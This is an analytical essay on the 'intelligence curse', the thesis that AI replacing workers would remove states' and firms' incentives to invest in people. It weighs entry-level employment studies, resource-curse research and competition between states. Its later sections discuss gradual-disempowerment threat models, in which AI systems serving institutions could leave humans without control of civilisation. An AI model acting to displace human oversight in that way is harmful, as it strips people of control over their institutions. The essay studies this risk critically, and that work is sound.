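# The intelligence curse: whether AI that replaces workers would end the incentive to invest in people

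## What is the intelligence curse, and are employers showing the first signs of it?

The intelligence curse is the thesis that states and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people once AI can do people's work. Today a government that wants more tax revenue has reason to educate its citizens, and a company that wants good staff has reason to train and pay them. If AI does the work, both can earn their money without most of the population. The name comes from the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, worse government or poorer citizens than comparable countries.

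Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the thesis over about four months. On 28 December 2024, Laine published an essay on capital and artificial general intelligence, arguing that AI able to replace labour would give society less reason to care about people and would entrench whoever already held power. In January 2025, Drago named the problem in his essay *The Intelligence Curse* and linked it to the record of oil states. In April they published a joint series, also titled *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which incorporated both essays and added remedies and a forecast of how AI will spread through firms.

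The comparison with oil is older than either essay. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, drew it in an undated letter to readers, *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, probably in 2023. Ng wrote that the ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil and spend the proceeds on security forces, and so has little reason to help the population thrive. He feared that AI would put other rulers in the same position, especially in less democratic countries. The investor Marc Andreessen had pointed out that Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible, which suggests that AI companies will want to spread AI just as widely. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one.

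### The argument step by step

Drago and Laine use OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Much of their argument depends on a stronger condition, which they call labour-replacing AI. Such AI does nearly all the tasks that people now earn wages for, and does them better, faster or more cheaply, so human work has little market value. The difference matters because AGI as OpenAI defines it could still leave people enough work to support decent wages.

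In the series, capital means things built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that can pay for them. Rent is income from controlling something scarce, minus the cost of supplying it. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and sells for $70, $50 is rent. A rentier state is funded largely by rents, usually from oil, instead of by taxes on its people's work.

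By "powerful actors" Drago and Laine mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape how people live. Such actors, they argue, care about ordinary people for two reasons, and kindness is neither of them. People yield a return, through taxes or profits. People also affect who keeps power, through votes or through credible threats to a regime. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

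1. A state that taxes work gains when its people become more productive, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and safety nets. A company that needs scarce skills has to offer good pay and conditions.
2. Labour-replacing AI does the same work for less, so companies stop hiring people and wages fall.
3. States now draw their revenue from AI companies and from the owners of land, energy and data centres, and little of it from ordinary people's work.
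4. Spending that makes people more productive no longer pays for itself.
5. People without wages have less to bargain with. AI can also do the work of soldiers and officials, so rulers need fewer people's cooperation.
6. States and companies act on these incentives, and competition punishes those that hold out. A state that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income may fall behind one that does not.
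7. The new arrangement becomes permanent. Drago expected this within one to five years of the moment when AI that beats people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

Steps 1 to 5 describe a weakening incentive. Step 6 is a claim about behaviour, and step 7 is a claim that nobody can undo the result. Each needs its own evidence. States already spend heavily on retired people, whose work they will never tax again, so losing the return does not by itself end the spending. But pensioners vote, which is the second of the two reasons for such spending.

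To illustrate the first reason with invented numbers, suppose that schooling costs a state $150,000 per pupil and adds $600,000 to the pupil's lifetime earnings, which the state taxes at 30%. The state collects $180,000 in tax, $30,000 more than it spent. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $120,000, the state collects only $36,000 and loses $114,000. It will then pay for schooling only if the pupil's political influence or officials' goodwill makes up for that loss.

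This calculation leaves out a good deal, including interest and any effects schools have on health or crime. But because the state breaks even at a gain of $500,000, the financial case for the school fails once AI has removed a sixth of the benefit, long before human work becomes worthless. Even a state that collected enormous sums from AI companies, and could easily afford the school, would no longer get its money back.

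Drago and Laine argue that people's preference for human workers won't be enough to keep some jobs human. They agree that most parents would rather have a human teacher, but say that nobody will have an incentive to fund the school and that parents without incomes cannot pay for it themselves. They also argue that an economy without wage earners would still have buyers, because companies and states can trade with one another and pursue their own projects. For example, an owner who wants to colonise Mars creates demand for steel and energy without ordinary consumers.

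It is harder to explain why displaced workers would not move to other jobs, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Here the series draws on arguments by the researcher Matthew Barnett. AI might expand the supply of labour so much that capital becomes the bottleneck and most income goes to its owners. Owners of land and other things in fixed supply might also capture a growing share. And AI systems can work for less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045, and two in three before 2125. So on the estimate that Drago and Laine themselves cite, wages will probably not collapse in the next two decades. The schooling example, however, requires only a smaller payoff from education.

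### Why money would matter more

Laine argues that money will matter more after AGI, and the joint series keeps his reasoning. This is the reverse of a common view among people who expect AGI, which is that money will stop mattering once machines produce everything in abundance. Investors can already buy factories and computers fairly easily, but they have trouble buying talent. Brilliant engineers are rare, an investor who lacks expertise cannot tell them from plausible ones, and the best of them often care more about their own projects than about salary. This is why rich investors back small teams of founders instead of hiring people to achieve the same result.

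Labour-replacing AI would remove each of these obstacles. Every buyer can have the same excellent AI researcher, because copying software costs little, and copying also drives the price down. A buyer can test the system and know what the next copy will do. The system has no artistic vision or rival ambition to get in the way. Drago compares choosing such a system to buying petrol, because a driver does not interview ten filling stations before choosing one. He contrasts labour-replacing AI with the laptop, which made office analysts more productive but needed an analyst to operate it. In his example, an AI agent does an analyst's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, with nobody operating it.

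Capital thus becomes a general substitute for labour. Laine concludes that people with capital can turn it into results more directly than any rich person can today, while people with only their labour lose their main way of rising. For example, a venture fund might run hundreds of AI-staffed start-ups without looking for founders, and machines would take over scientific discovery early because its results are easy to check. He thinks politics would be less affected, since voters will probably want human politicians. He doesn't expect redistribution to restore the balance, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. His best case is a society like Norway, but much richer, more unequal and unusually static, where everyone lives well and family fortunes from before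 AGI determine who has influence.

The conclusion about mobility is the weaker of the two. Cheap talent helps buyers with little money as well as those with a lot, and Laine grants that AI has so far made it easier to start a company with a small team. His argument holds only if AI also replaces the founder's judgement about what is worth building. He thinks this likely, but he allows that AI may remain a tool and entrepreneurs may keep succeeding after most other work has gone.

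### From a hiring freeze to a firm without staff

Drago and Laine call their forecast of how this would begin "pyramid replacement." Large office-based companies have many junior employees and few senior ones, and each year they refill the bottom of the pyramid with graduates, who do simple work while they learn the business. Once AI agents can do that work, Drago and Laine expect most companies to use them and hire fewer beginners. They expect few companies to dismiss everyone at once, because the early systems will have faults and mass layoffs look bad.

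As AI systems improve, companies stop hiring entry-level workers, and the next layer up begins to shrink. Companies then lay people off, often when a recession or a poor quarter gives managers a reason, and the most junior layers disappear. AI then takes over nearly all roles, leaving only the top executives. In the sixth and last stage, a few boards conclude that AI runs the company better than the executives, and replace them too.

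Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative and add caveats to the rest. Regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could all slow the process. It will probably advance unevenly, with software jobs going earlier than jobs at the same level that depend on long-range planning. Industries that rely on prestige or personal relationships may keep their senior people. Small businesses and physical work follow different patterns. Drago and Laine present the sequence as a default that policy or technology could change.

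A company hires juniors partly for the work they do now and partly to have experienced staff in twenty years. If it freezes junior hiring, it gives up both benefits. That makes sense if it expects AI to do the senior work too, or if it hopes to poach people its competitors have trained. Either way, it has stopped investing in people, so the freeze is a small instance of the curse as well as a step towards it.

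### Entry-level jobs since ChatGPT

The first stage is specific enough to check. If it has begun, we would expect employers to be hiring fewer beginners for jobs that AI can do, but not yet dismissing many people.

The most recent figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore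 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025.

The details fit the forecast fairly well. The gap comes from hiring, as young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. They found that employment growth among the youngest workers was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Use of AI to assist workers had no significant link with their employment.

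Whether AI caused the decline is another matter, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. When they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is best at exactly the book knowledge that colleges teach. The timing is untidy as well. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed, and of the 30 points it has lost since mid-2020, about 13 merely undo that boom. The comparison with national data seems to me-

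rit the most caution. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 2 points is too little to tell from zero. Nobody should quote the 19% as a figure for the whole country.

An exposure rating also records what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for evidence of actual use. In a version updated in May 2026, they use the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025 just over 10,000 firms had done so, fewer than 4% of the total but with about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until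 the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in the adopters' advertisements for junior posts.

The decline starts surprisingly early. Firms seldom reorganise around a new technology within weeks, and the chatbots of early 2023 could not do a junior analyst's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut back on hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, though they cannot test this with their data. That explanation would be consistent with the intelligence curse, since the incentive to invest in a person depends on what the investor expects that person to be worth later. It would also mean the decline could reverse, because firms that had overestimated AI would have to start hiring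 again.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, even those that also bought their own systems and trained their staff. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Pay and hours were no different for workers who used chatbots than for those who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The content of the work did change, with 85% of users putting the time they saved into other tasks.

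Junior jobs shrank at American firms that adopted AI, while Danish adopters did not differ from other firms. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a firm that recruits a specialist to rebuild its operations has gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. Employers in general may also have reduced junior hiring in expectation of AI, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss that effect. Or something unrelated to AI may be hurting beginners in these occupations in both countries. The Danish data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, whereas pyramid replacement depends on agents that do a whole job. Another working paper, by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, is consistent with the American payroll data. According to ProMarket, it found little sign of fewer jobs overall but slower hiring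 of the youngest workers. The evidence for a hiring slowdown now looks fairly solid, but AI could account for most of it or rather little.

Students seem to have noticed. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), American computing enrolment fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose 0.6%. The National Student Clearinghouse had already recorded declines in computing of between 3.6% and 14.0% in autumn 2025, depending on the type of institution and level of study. A Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that the earlier fall reflected a loss of international students as well as the rise of AI. Students are cutting this investment themselves, unlike in Drago and Laine's account, where powerful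 actors do so. Many also seem to be investing in other fields instead. Enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose 6.2%.

Firms would also freeze junior hiring if AI made experienced workers more valuable and beginners less so. In that case, they would keep their senior staff. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations has grown by about 10% since November 2022, which fits this explanation better than pyramid replacement, in which AI replaces workers from the bottom of a firm upward. The case for pyramid replacement would be stronger if experienced staff in exposed jobs began to lose them in large numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one suggestive finding of that sort, higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California, but they found nothing like it in their own records.

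Drago and Laine propose watching the make-up of state revenue for signs of the curse. For the steps that concern governments, this is a better indicator than employment figures, because a country could lose half its entry-level office jobs and still tax everyone else's work. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is taking hold when ordinary rich countries' budgets come to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Norway is an awkward example for them, because its government gets nearly a third of its money from oil and still schools and looks after its citizens about as well as any in the world.

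## Does the record of oil-rich states support the comparison?

A government that depends on taxes usually has to bargain with taxpayers, who expect something back, while a ruler with an oil field does not. Drago and Laine base their comparison on this difference in *The Intelligence Curse*, citing two scholars who wrote in 1997. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that states that depend on the same source of revenue come to resemble one another, as do their leaders' decisions. The sociologist Miguel Centeno stressed the importance of taxing citizens in the development of a state. Drago and Laine argue that an oil state builds what it needs to get the oil to port and has little reason to build more, and that its citizens have little leverage because they contribute almost nothing to the budget.

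Researchers disagree about what rulers then do with the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes two opposing predictions. Formal models of oil regimes predict neglect, because a ruler gains little from a healthy, educated population and may have reason to fear one. Rentier-state theory, which grew out of studies of the Middle East, predicts generosity, because rulers can afford to buy their people's acquiescence. Eibl and Hertog count Karl among those who expect generosity, though Drago and Laine cite her to support an account of neglect. The intelligence curse argument depends on the prediction of neglect. If rentier-state theory is right, a government living on AI revenue might look after its citizens quite well while ignoring their opinions.

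### Which countries live on rents?

Drago and Laine's fiscal test is whether the budgets of ordinary rich countries come to look like those of oil states. They start from 2022, when corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*, published in July 2026, puts the latest figure at 11.9%, for 2023. According to Accounting Times' *Labour taxes leading a boost in OECD revenues*, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023 and accounted for half of the rise in taxation since 2011. If anything, rich states were coming to depend more on their people's work. But these figures stop before AI agents became useful, so they are a baseline for the test and not evidence against the thesis.

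The share of tax revenue that comes from companies is an imperfect warning sign. Corporate taxes supply 21.4% of tax revenue in Africa, nearly twice the OECD share, but they amount to a smaller share of GDP (3.3%, against 3.8% in the OECD). Their share of revenue is high because African governments collect so little from other taxes. Total taxes average 16.1% of GDP in Africa and 33.7% in the OECD. Corporate taxes can also depend on ordinary people, since a supermarket, for example, makes its profits from customers who earn wages. A better warning sign would be a lasting fall in taxes on work and consumption, relative to GDP, in a country where corporate taxes were rising.

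The series includes Norway among the states that draw most of their earnings from resources. But by Drago and Laine's own figure, about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so it still has a large financial stake in its citizens' work. Norway's good schools show that a well-run state can handle oil money, but we can't infer from them how Norway would behave if it could do without taxpayers.

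The Democratic Republic of Congo is a worse fit. Drago and Laine point to its $24 trillion of untapped minerals and ask how a country so rich can be so poor, with 73.5% of its people living on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals produce no revenue, so they cannot have freed the government from relying on taxpayers. The more relevant figure is mining's share of state revenue, which is about a third. Even so, the causation may run the other way, with bad government helping to explain why the minerals are untapped. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a series of studies showing that companies explore and extract less in countries with undemocratic governments or constant conflict. Ross also notes that petroleum is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions, and Congo's wealth is mostly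 in other minerals.

### Is there a resource curse at all?

The answer depends on which harm the curse is supposed to cause. The claim that resources slow economic growth has not held up well. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of papers in the field find that resources harm growth, 40% find no effect and 20% find a benefit. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, the paper found only weak support for a curse. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2016) pooled more than twice as many estimates and found a "soft curse" in developing countries. This dispute has limited bearing on the intelligence curse, because Drago and Laine expect the economy to boom while most people lose out.

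The evidence on democracy is stronger, though it has had serious critics. Ross concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases corruption and helps start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and his review. He also cites a meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

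Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and researchers who run a regression across countries can easily mistake the effects of those other differences for effects of oil. So Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. They found no systematic tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, they judged that at most eight might have suffered a resource curse.

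Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data by period. No country produced much oil before 1918, so most of those two centuries cannot be used to test its effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, defined as countries with at least $100 of oil income per person. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. Many oil states did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but far less than countries without oil. Ross was defending his own earlier work, but his reply uses his opponents' data and I find it convincing.

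The series' argument depends most on evidence that governments with oil neglect schools and health, but the research on this is thinner. Eibl and Hertog report that most studies do find less spending or worse results, but they also point out that many are flawed because they compare countries with the same GDP per head. Oil inflates GDP, so these studies compare a poor country that strikes oil with countries that grew rich through industry, which makes its schools look bad. The few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve human development.

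Brookings' *Are natural resources a curse, a blessing, or a double-edged sword?* offers a way to reconcile the results. It describes a study of more than 100 countries that related their resource wealth in the 1970s to their later development. Resource money directly improved education and other outcomes but also worsened them by weakening institutions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The harm to institutions came more from depending on resources than from having a lot of them. Canada and the Republic of Congo both had resource rents of about $1,200 a head in 2013, but these were 2.3% of Canada's GDP and 42.3% of Congo's. That distinction fits Drago and Laine's argument, which is about economies with no other important source of income. *We Don't Need No Education?* (2025) also fits their argument. It covers Kazakhstan's 14 provinces and two main cities from 2000 to 2019 and finds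 that regions reliant on minerals spend very little on education.

### What made Oman build schools

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both started out very poor, and each had one autocrat who ruled for decades after the 1970s. They also received similar resource rents between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a head. But child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Infant mortality counts only deaths in the first year of life, so if anything the comparison makes Equatorial Guinea's record look better than it was.

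Oil money alone did not lead Oman's government to invest in its people. Production began in the 1960s under Sultan Said, who hated debt and distrusted schools. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Meanwhile, a left-wing revolt in the southern region of Dhofar grew into a movement to overthrow the regime, and a second group began organising in the north. In July 1970 the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos started building schools and clinics within days, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Rising oil income let him keep up military spending too, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

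Eibl and Hertog drew a general theory from this case. Autocrats with oil build welfare states when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government, since giving up part of the oil money is better than losing all of it. Rulers without oil may want to do the same but cannot afford it. To test the theory, they used a database that rates the strength of movements against the political system in each country and year. For each oil-rich country that faced a serious threat, they used countries that had faced none to estimate how schooling and health care would have developed without it.

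Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment rose about 15 percentage points above that estimate, and access to health care and good schooling became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Neither separatist revolts nor revolts in countries without oil brought consistent improvement. The effect seems to come from left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, although there were too few movements of other kinds to be sure.

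Drago and Laine accept the finding but give three reasons not to rely on it. The ruler's underlying incentive to neglect people remains. A regime that has bought off its people can return to repression. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones may also remove the threat of revolt.

Eibl and Hertog's evidence counts against the second reason. They found that welfare states tend to survive once they exist, and Oman still provides generous services half a century after its rebels disappeared. But part of their explanation is that cutting a popular programme gives opponents a cause to organise around. A regime that could stop any opposition from organising would have less to fear from making cuts. Much therefore depends on the third reason, which the record of oil states cannot test.

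Drago and Laine also quote Eibl and Hertog as expecting that, other things being equal, oil regimes will be narrow, corrupt and stingy. This is an assumption of the theory, and Eibl and Hertog state that their method could not test whether oil rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil do. Their study is good evidence that a threatened autocrat will spend, but much weaker evidence that a secure one will not.

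### Countries that were democratic first

Democracies seem to fare better, and Norway is the usual example. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, therefore doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway.

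Their statistical support comes from *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), which examined 12 developing countries. It compared each one with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries without large oil finds that had matched its democracy score beforehand. On average, the oil countries ended up 8% less democratic than their twins. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its twin scored 6. India and Colombia, the only two that were highly democratic to begin with, showed no significant effect. Masi and Ricciuti argue that rulers try to shut out rivals to keep the remaining oil for themselves, and that democratic institutions stop them.

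Two countries are a small basis for a general rule, and neither depended heavily on its resources. In the years before oil discoveries peaked, resource rents were about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia. Norway is not in the sample. Masi and Ricciuti also measured the effect of passing that peak, when rulers can see that new finds are slowing down. Competition for a shrinking resource is a poor model for AI, which Drago and Laine expect to keep growing.

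Still, other work reaches similar conclusions. Masi and Ricciuti cite a broader study by Kevin Tsui, who found that large oil discoveries slow the move to democracy in autocracies but have no such effect in countries that are already democratic. In a study of 62 developing countries, Masi and other colleagues argue that whether rents weaken a government's reason to build a tax system depends on how limited its leaders' power is and how easily they can seize the money.

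### Would AI behave like oil?

Drago and Laine think that AI's curse would be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, so even a comfortable oil state has some reason to develop its people. Their example is Saudi Arabia, which plans to diversify its economy and has begun to reform its treatment of women. AI will not run out, and it will probably keep improving. Oil also pays for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, as AI might. This second difference seems more important to me, and the history of Oman supports it. Sultan Said spent three-quarters of his budget on defence and still lost his throne to his son. Eibl and Hertog list defections from the security forces among the main risks of repression, and a ruler with automated forces would have fewer people who could defect.

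In other respects AI is less like oil. An oil field keeps most of its value while its owner does nothing, whereas an AI model loses value as soon as a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Critics of the comparison conclude that AI companies cannot collect rents passively, since any that stopped spending on the next model would soon fall behind. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, the technology commentator Alvin Wang Graylin (2026) similarly argues that the first laboratory to reach AGI will not capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is chasing. Laine's own argument about money also lends support to this view, because he expects copying to make AI talent cheap. If the price of AI falls close to the cost of running it, the companies that sell it will earn little rent.

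Competition of this kind could erode AI companies' profits without helping workers much. Rents would move to whatever stayed scarce, such as land, energy and chips, and Drago and Laine already expect landlords and energy companies to do better than ever. A company that has to put all its revenue into its next model also can't spend that money on staff. Competition would make AI's products cheaper, which helps anyone who still has an income, but it would not give employers a reason to train people for work that a machine can do for less.

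Who collects the rents matters a great deal to governments, however. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies, known as the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments took control of the industry in the 1970s by nationalising it or renegotiating contracts, and Andersen and Ross find that oil began to hold back democracy only after that. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, because the technology is in private hands. It may also be hard to tax. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2025) warns that growth from AI may not bring governments a matching rise in revenue, because capital can move abroad and its owners have political influence. A state that failed to tax AI would run short of money as wages fell, but it would still need its citizens because it would depend on their taxes.

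Drago and Laine expect states to tax AI companies more as these companies grow, but they also expect that any state that taxed the companies to fund a basic income would lose out to competing countries. Both could be true if governments raised only enough for their own purposes. Oil states have not faced quite this problem, because an oil field cannot move to a country with lower taxes.

The last difference is the starting point. Oman had three schools when Qaboos took power, and the rulers of Equatorial Guinea could neglect their people by not building public services. AI would arrive in countries where people already have schools, pensions and incomes and would resist losing them. Many oil-state governments never provided these things, but few took them away from a rich population because they no longer needed its work. A government could take them away gradually, by letting school budgets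 fall behind rising costs for twenty years, but that would be much slower than the one to five years that Drago forecast.

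## Would people whose work is not needed lose their political power?

People in rich democracies who lost their jobs to AI could still vote, and would presumably vote to protect their schools and pensions. Anyone defending the thesis therefore has to explain why voting would stop protecting them. Drago and Laine accept that incentives alone don't determine what a society does, because cultures and institutions change slowly. But they expect societies to follow incentives in the long run because states compete, and a state that keeps an expensive social arrangement may lose to one that drops it.

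### Competition between states

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, compares ways of organising a society by how well people live under them and how well the resulting societies compete with other states. In their model, technology determines which arrangements are possible. Competition then eliminates the weaker ones, and governments can choose only among the rest.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a state survives only if its competitiveness is within 2 points of the strongest state's. The best society possible today scores 10 for competitiveness and 8 for welfare. A new technology then makes two other societies possible, a kinder one that scores 11 for competitiveness and 12 for welfare, and a harsh one that scores 15 and 4. Once one state turns harsh, every other state needs a competitiveness score of at least 13 to survive. Today's society and the kinder one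 both fall short, so people end up with a welfare score of 4, although the same technology could have given them 12.

Drago and Laine use the change from bronze to iron as a historical example. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron could arm whole armies of infantry. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine also draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argued that farming pushed societies towards hierarchy, and that industry later rewarded states with educated workers and free markets.

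In the model, a technology could make people worse off without anyone wanting that, but how fast this happens depends on how states lose to their rivals. Bronze Age states could be conquered. Conquest is now rare, and a country that grows more slowly than its neighbours usually survives. Countries with generous pensions have competed with less generous ones for decades. Laine accepts that this kind of selection is often slow, but thinks calendar years may be the wrong measure if AI speeds up everything else.

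Some people expect AI to end the competition. It might create so much wealth that even the losers live well, let one state or company dominate all the others, or give humanity much better ways to coordinate. Drago and Laine reply that growing wealth has not stopped states from quarrelling, and that nobody could remove a dominant power that became corrupt. They have more hope for coordination, but expect AI to replace workers first.

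### An economy without ordinary customers

Companies need customers, which seems to give them a stake in people's wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If every company replaced its workers, most companies would lose their market.

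Drago and Laine point out that buyers don't have to be wage earners. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 5%, the owners of capital and land would receive the difference, and companies would compete to supply whatever those owners wanted. Drago expects cafés and marketing firms to decline as a result. Oil states already work somewhat like this, since most of their customers are foreigners.

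This works as accounting if the owners spend or invest the money. If they held on to it during a rapid transition, the economy would go into a slump. The change would also hurt some companies far more than others. Supermarkets and carmakers would lose their customers long before power companies did, so many companies would have their own reasons to want ordinary people to have money. But as those companies shrank, their political influence would probably shrink too.

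### What institutions owe to needing people

In a paper published in January 2025, three months before the joint series, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to take it. Institutions now give people roughly what they want because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

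The economy depends on people for work, and people use the money they earn to decide what gets made. States depend on people for taxes and for soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read, a harmful ideology could survive even if it ruined its human followers.

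Losses in one of these areas cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix a loss in one area may only move the problem to another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, it gains power over people, because they depend on it for their living and it no longer needs them for revenue.

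Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice and AI systems carry out the laws, so voters have less and less influence. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford some necessities.

The series and the paper agree that people are safer when institutions need them. In the series, powerful actors come out ahead by following their own interests, but in the paper even presidents and chief executives may lose control, because each hands decisions to AI to keep up with rivals and together they reach a result none wanted. The paper also gives culture as much weight as the economy and the state, and Laine concedes that the series neglects culture.

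### Would the powerful lose control too?

The researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, humans will keep power, though it will be concentrated among a few of them. When wages disappear, he says, income will go to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. Their spending will also still determine which films and books succeed.

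Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether their rivalry was about to ruin them all, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend.

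Kulveit replies that AI systems in a government would serve the institution, whoever was nominally in charge. He points to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money, while today's king has hardly any say. But English kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than quiet, gradual change. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II was later driven from the throne.

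A better answer is that cooperation is difficult. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, discussed in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin how people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another co-author wrote that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would not necessarily solve collective action problems. An honest adviser might tell each leader that being the only one to stop would mean defeat. Leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.

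All this shows how leaders could fail to stop, but not that they probably would, so Davidson's doubts about the paper's boldest claim seem justified. But even if Davidson is right, ordinary people would be little better off. Davidson accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work had no value, and that a small number of owners, executives and officials might end up with the power, which is close to what Drago and Laine predict.

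The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that accounts like the paper's treat technology as driving society and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. He expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology itself does.

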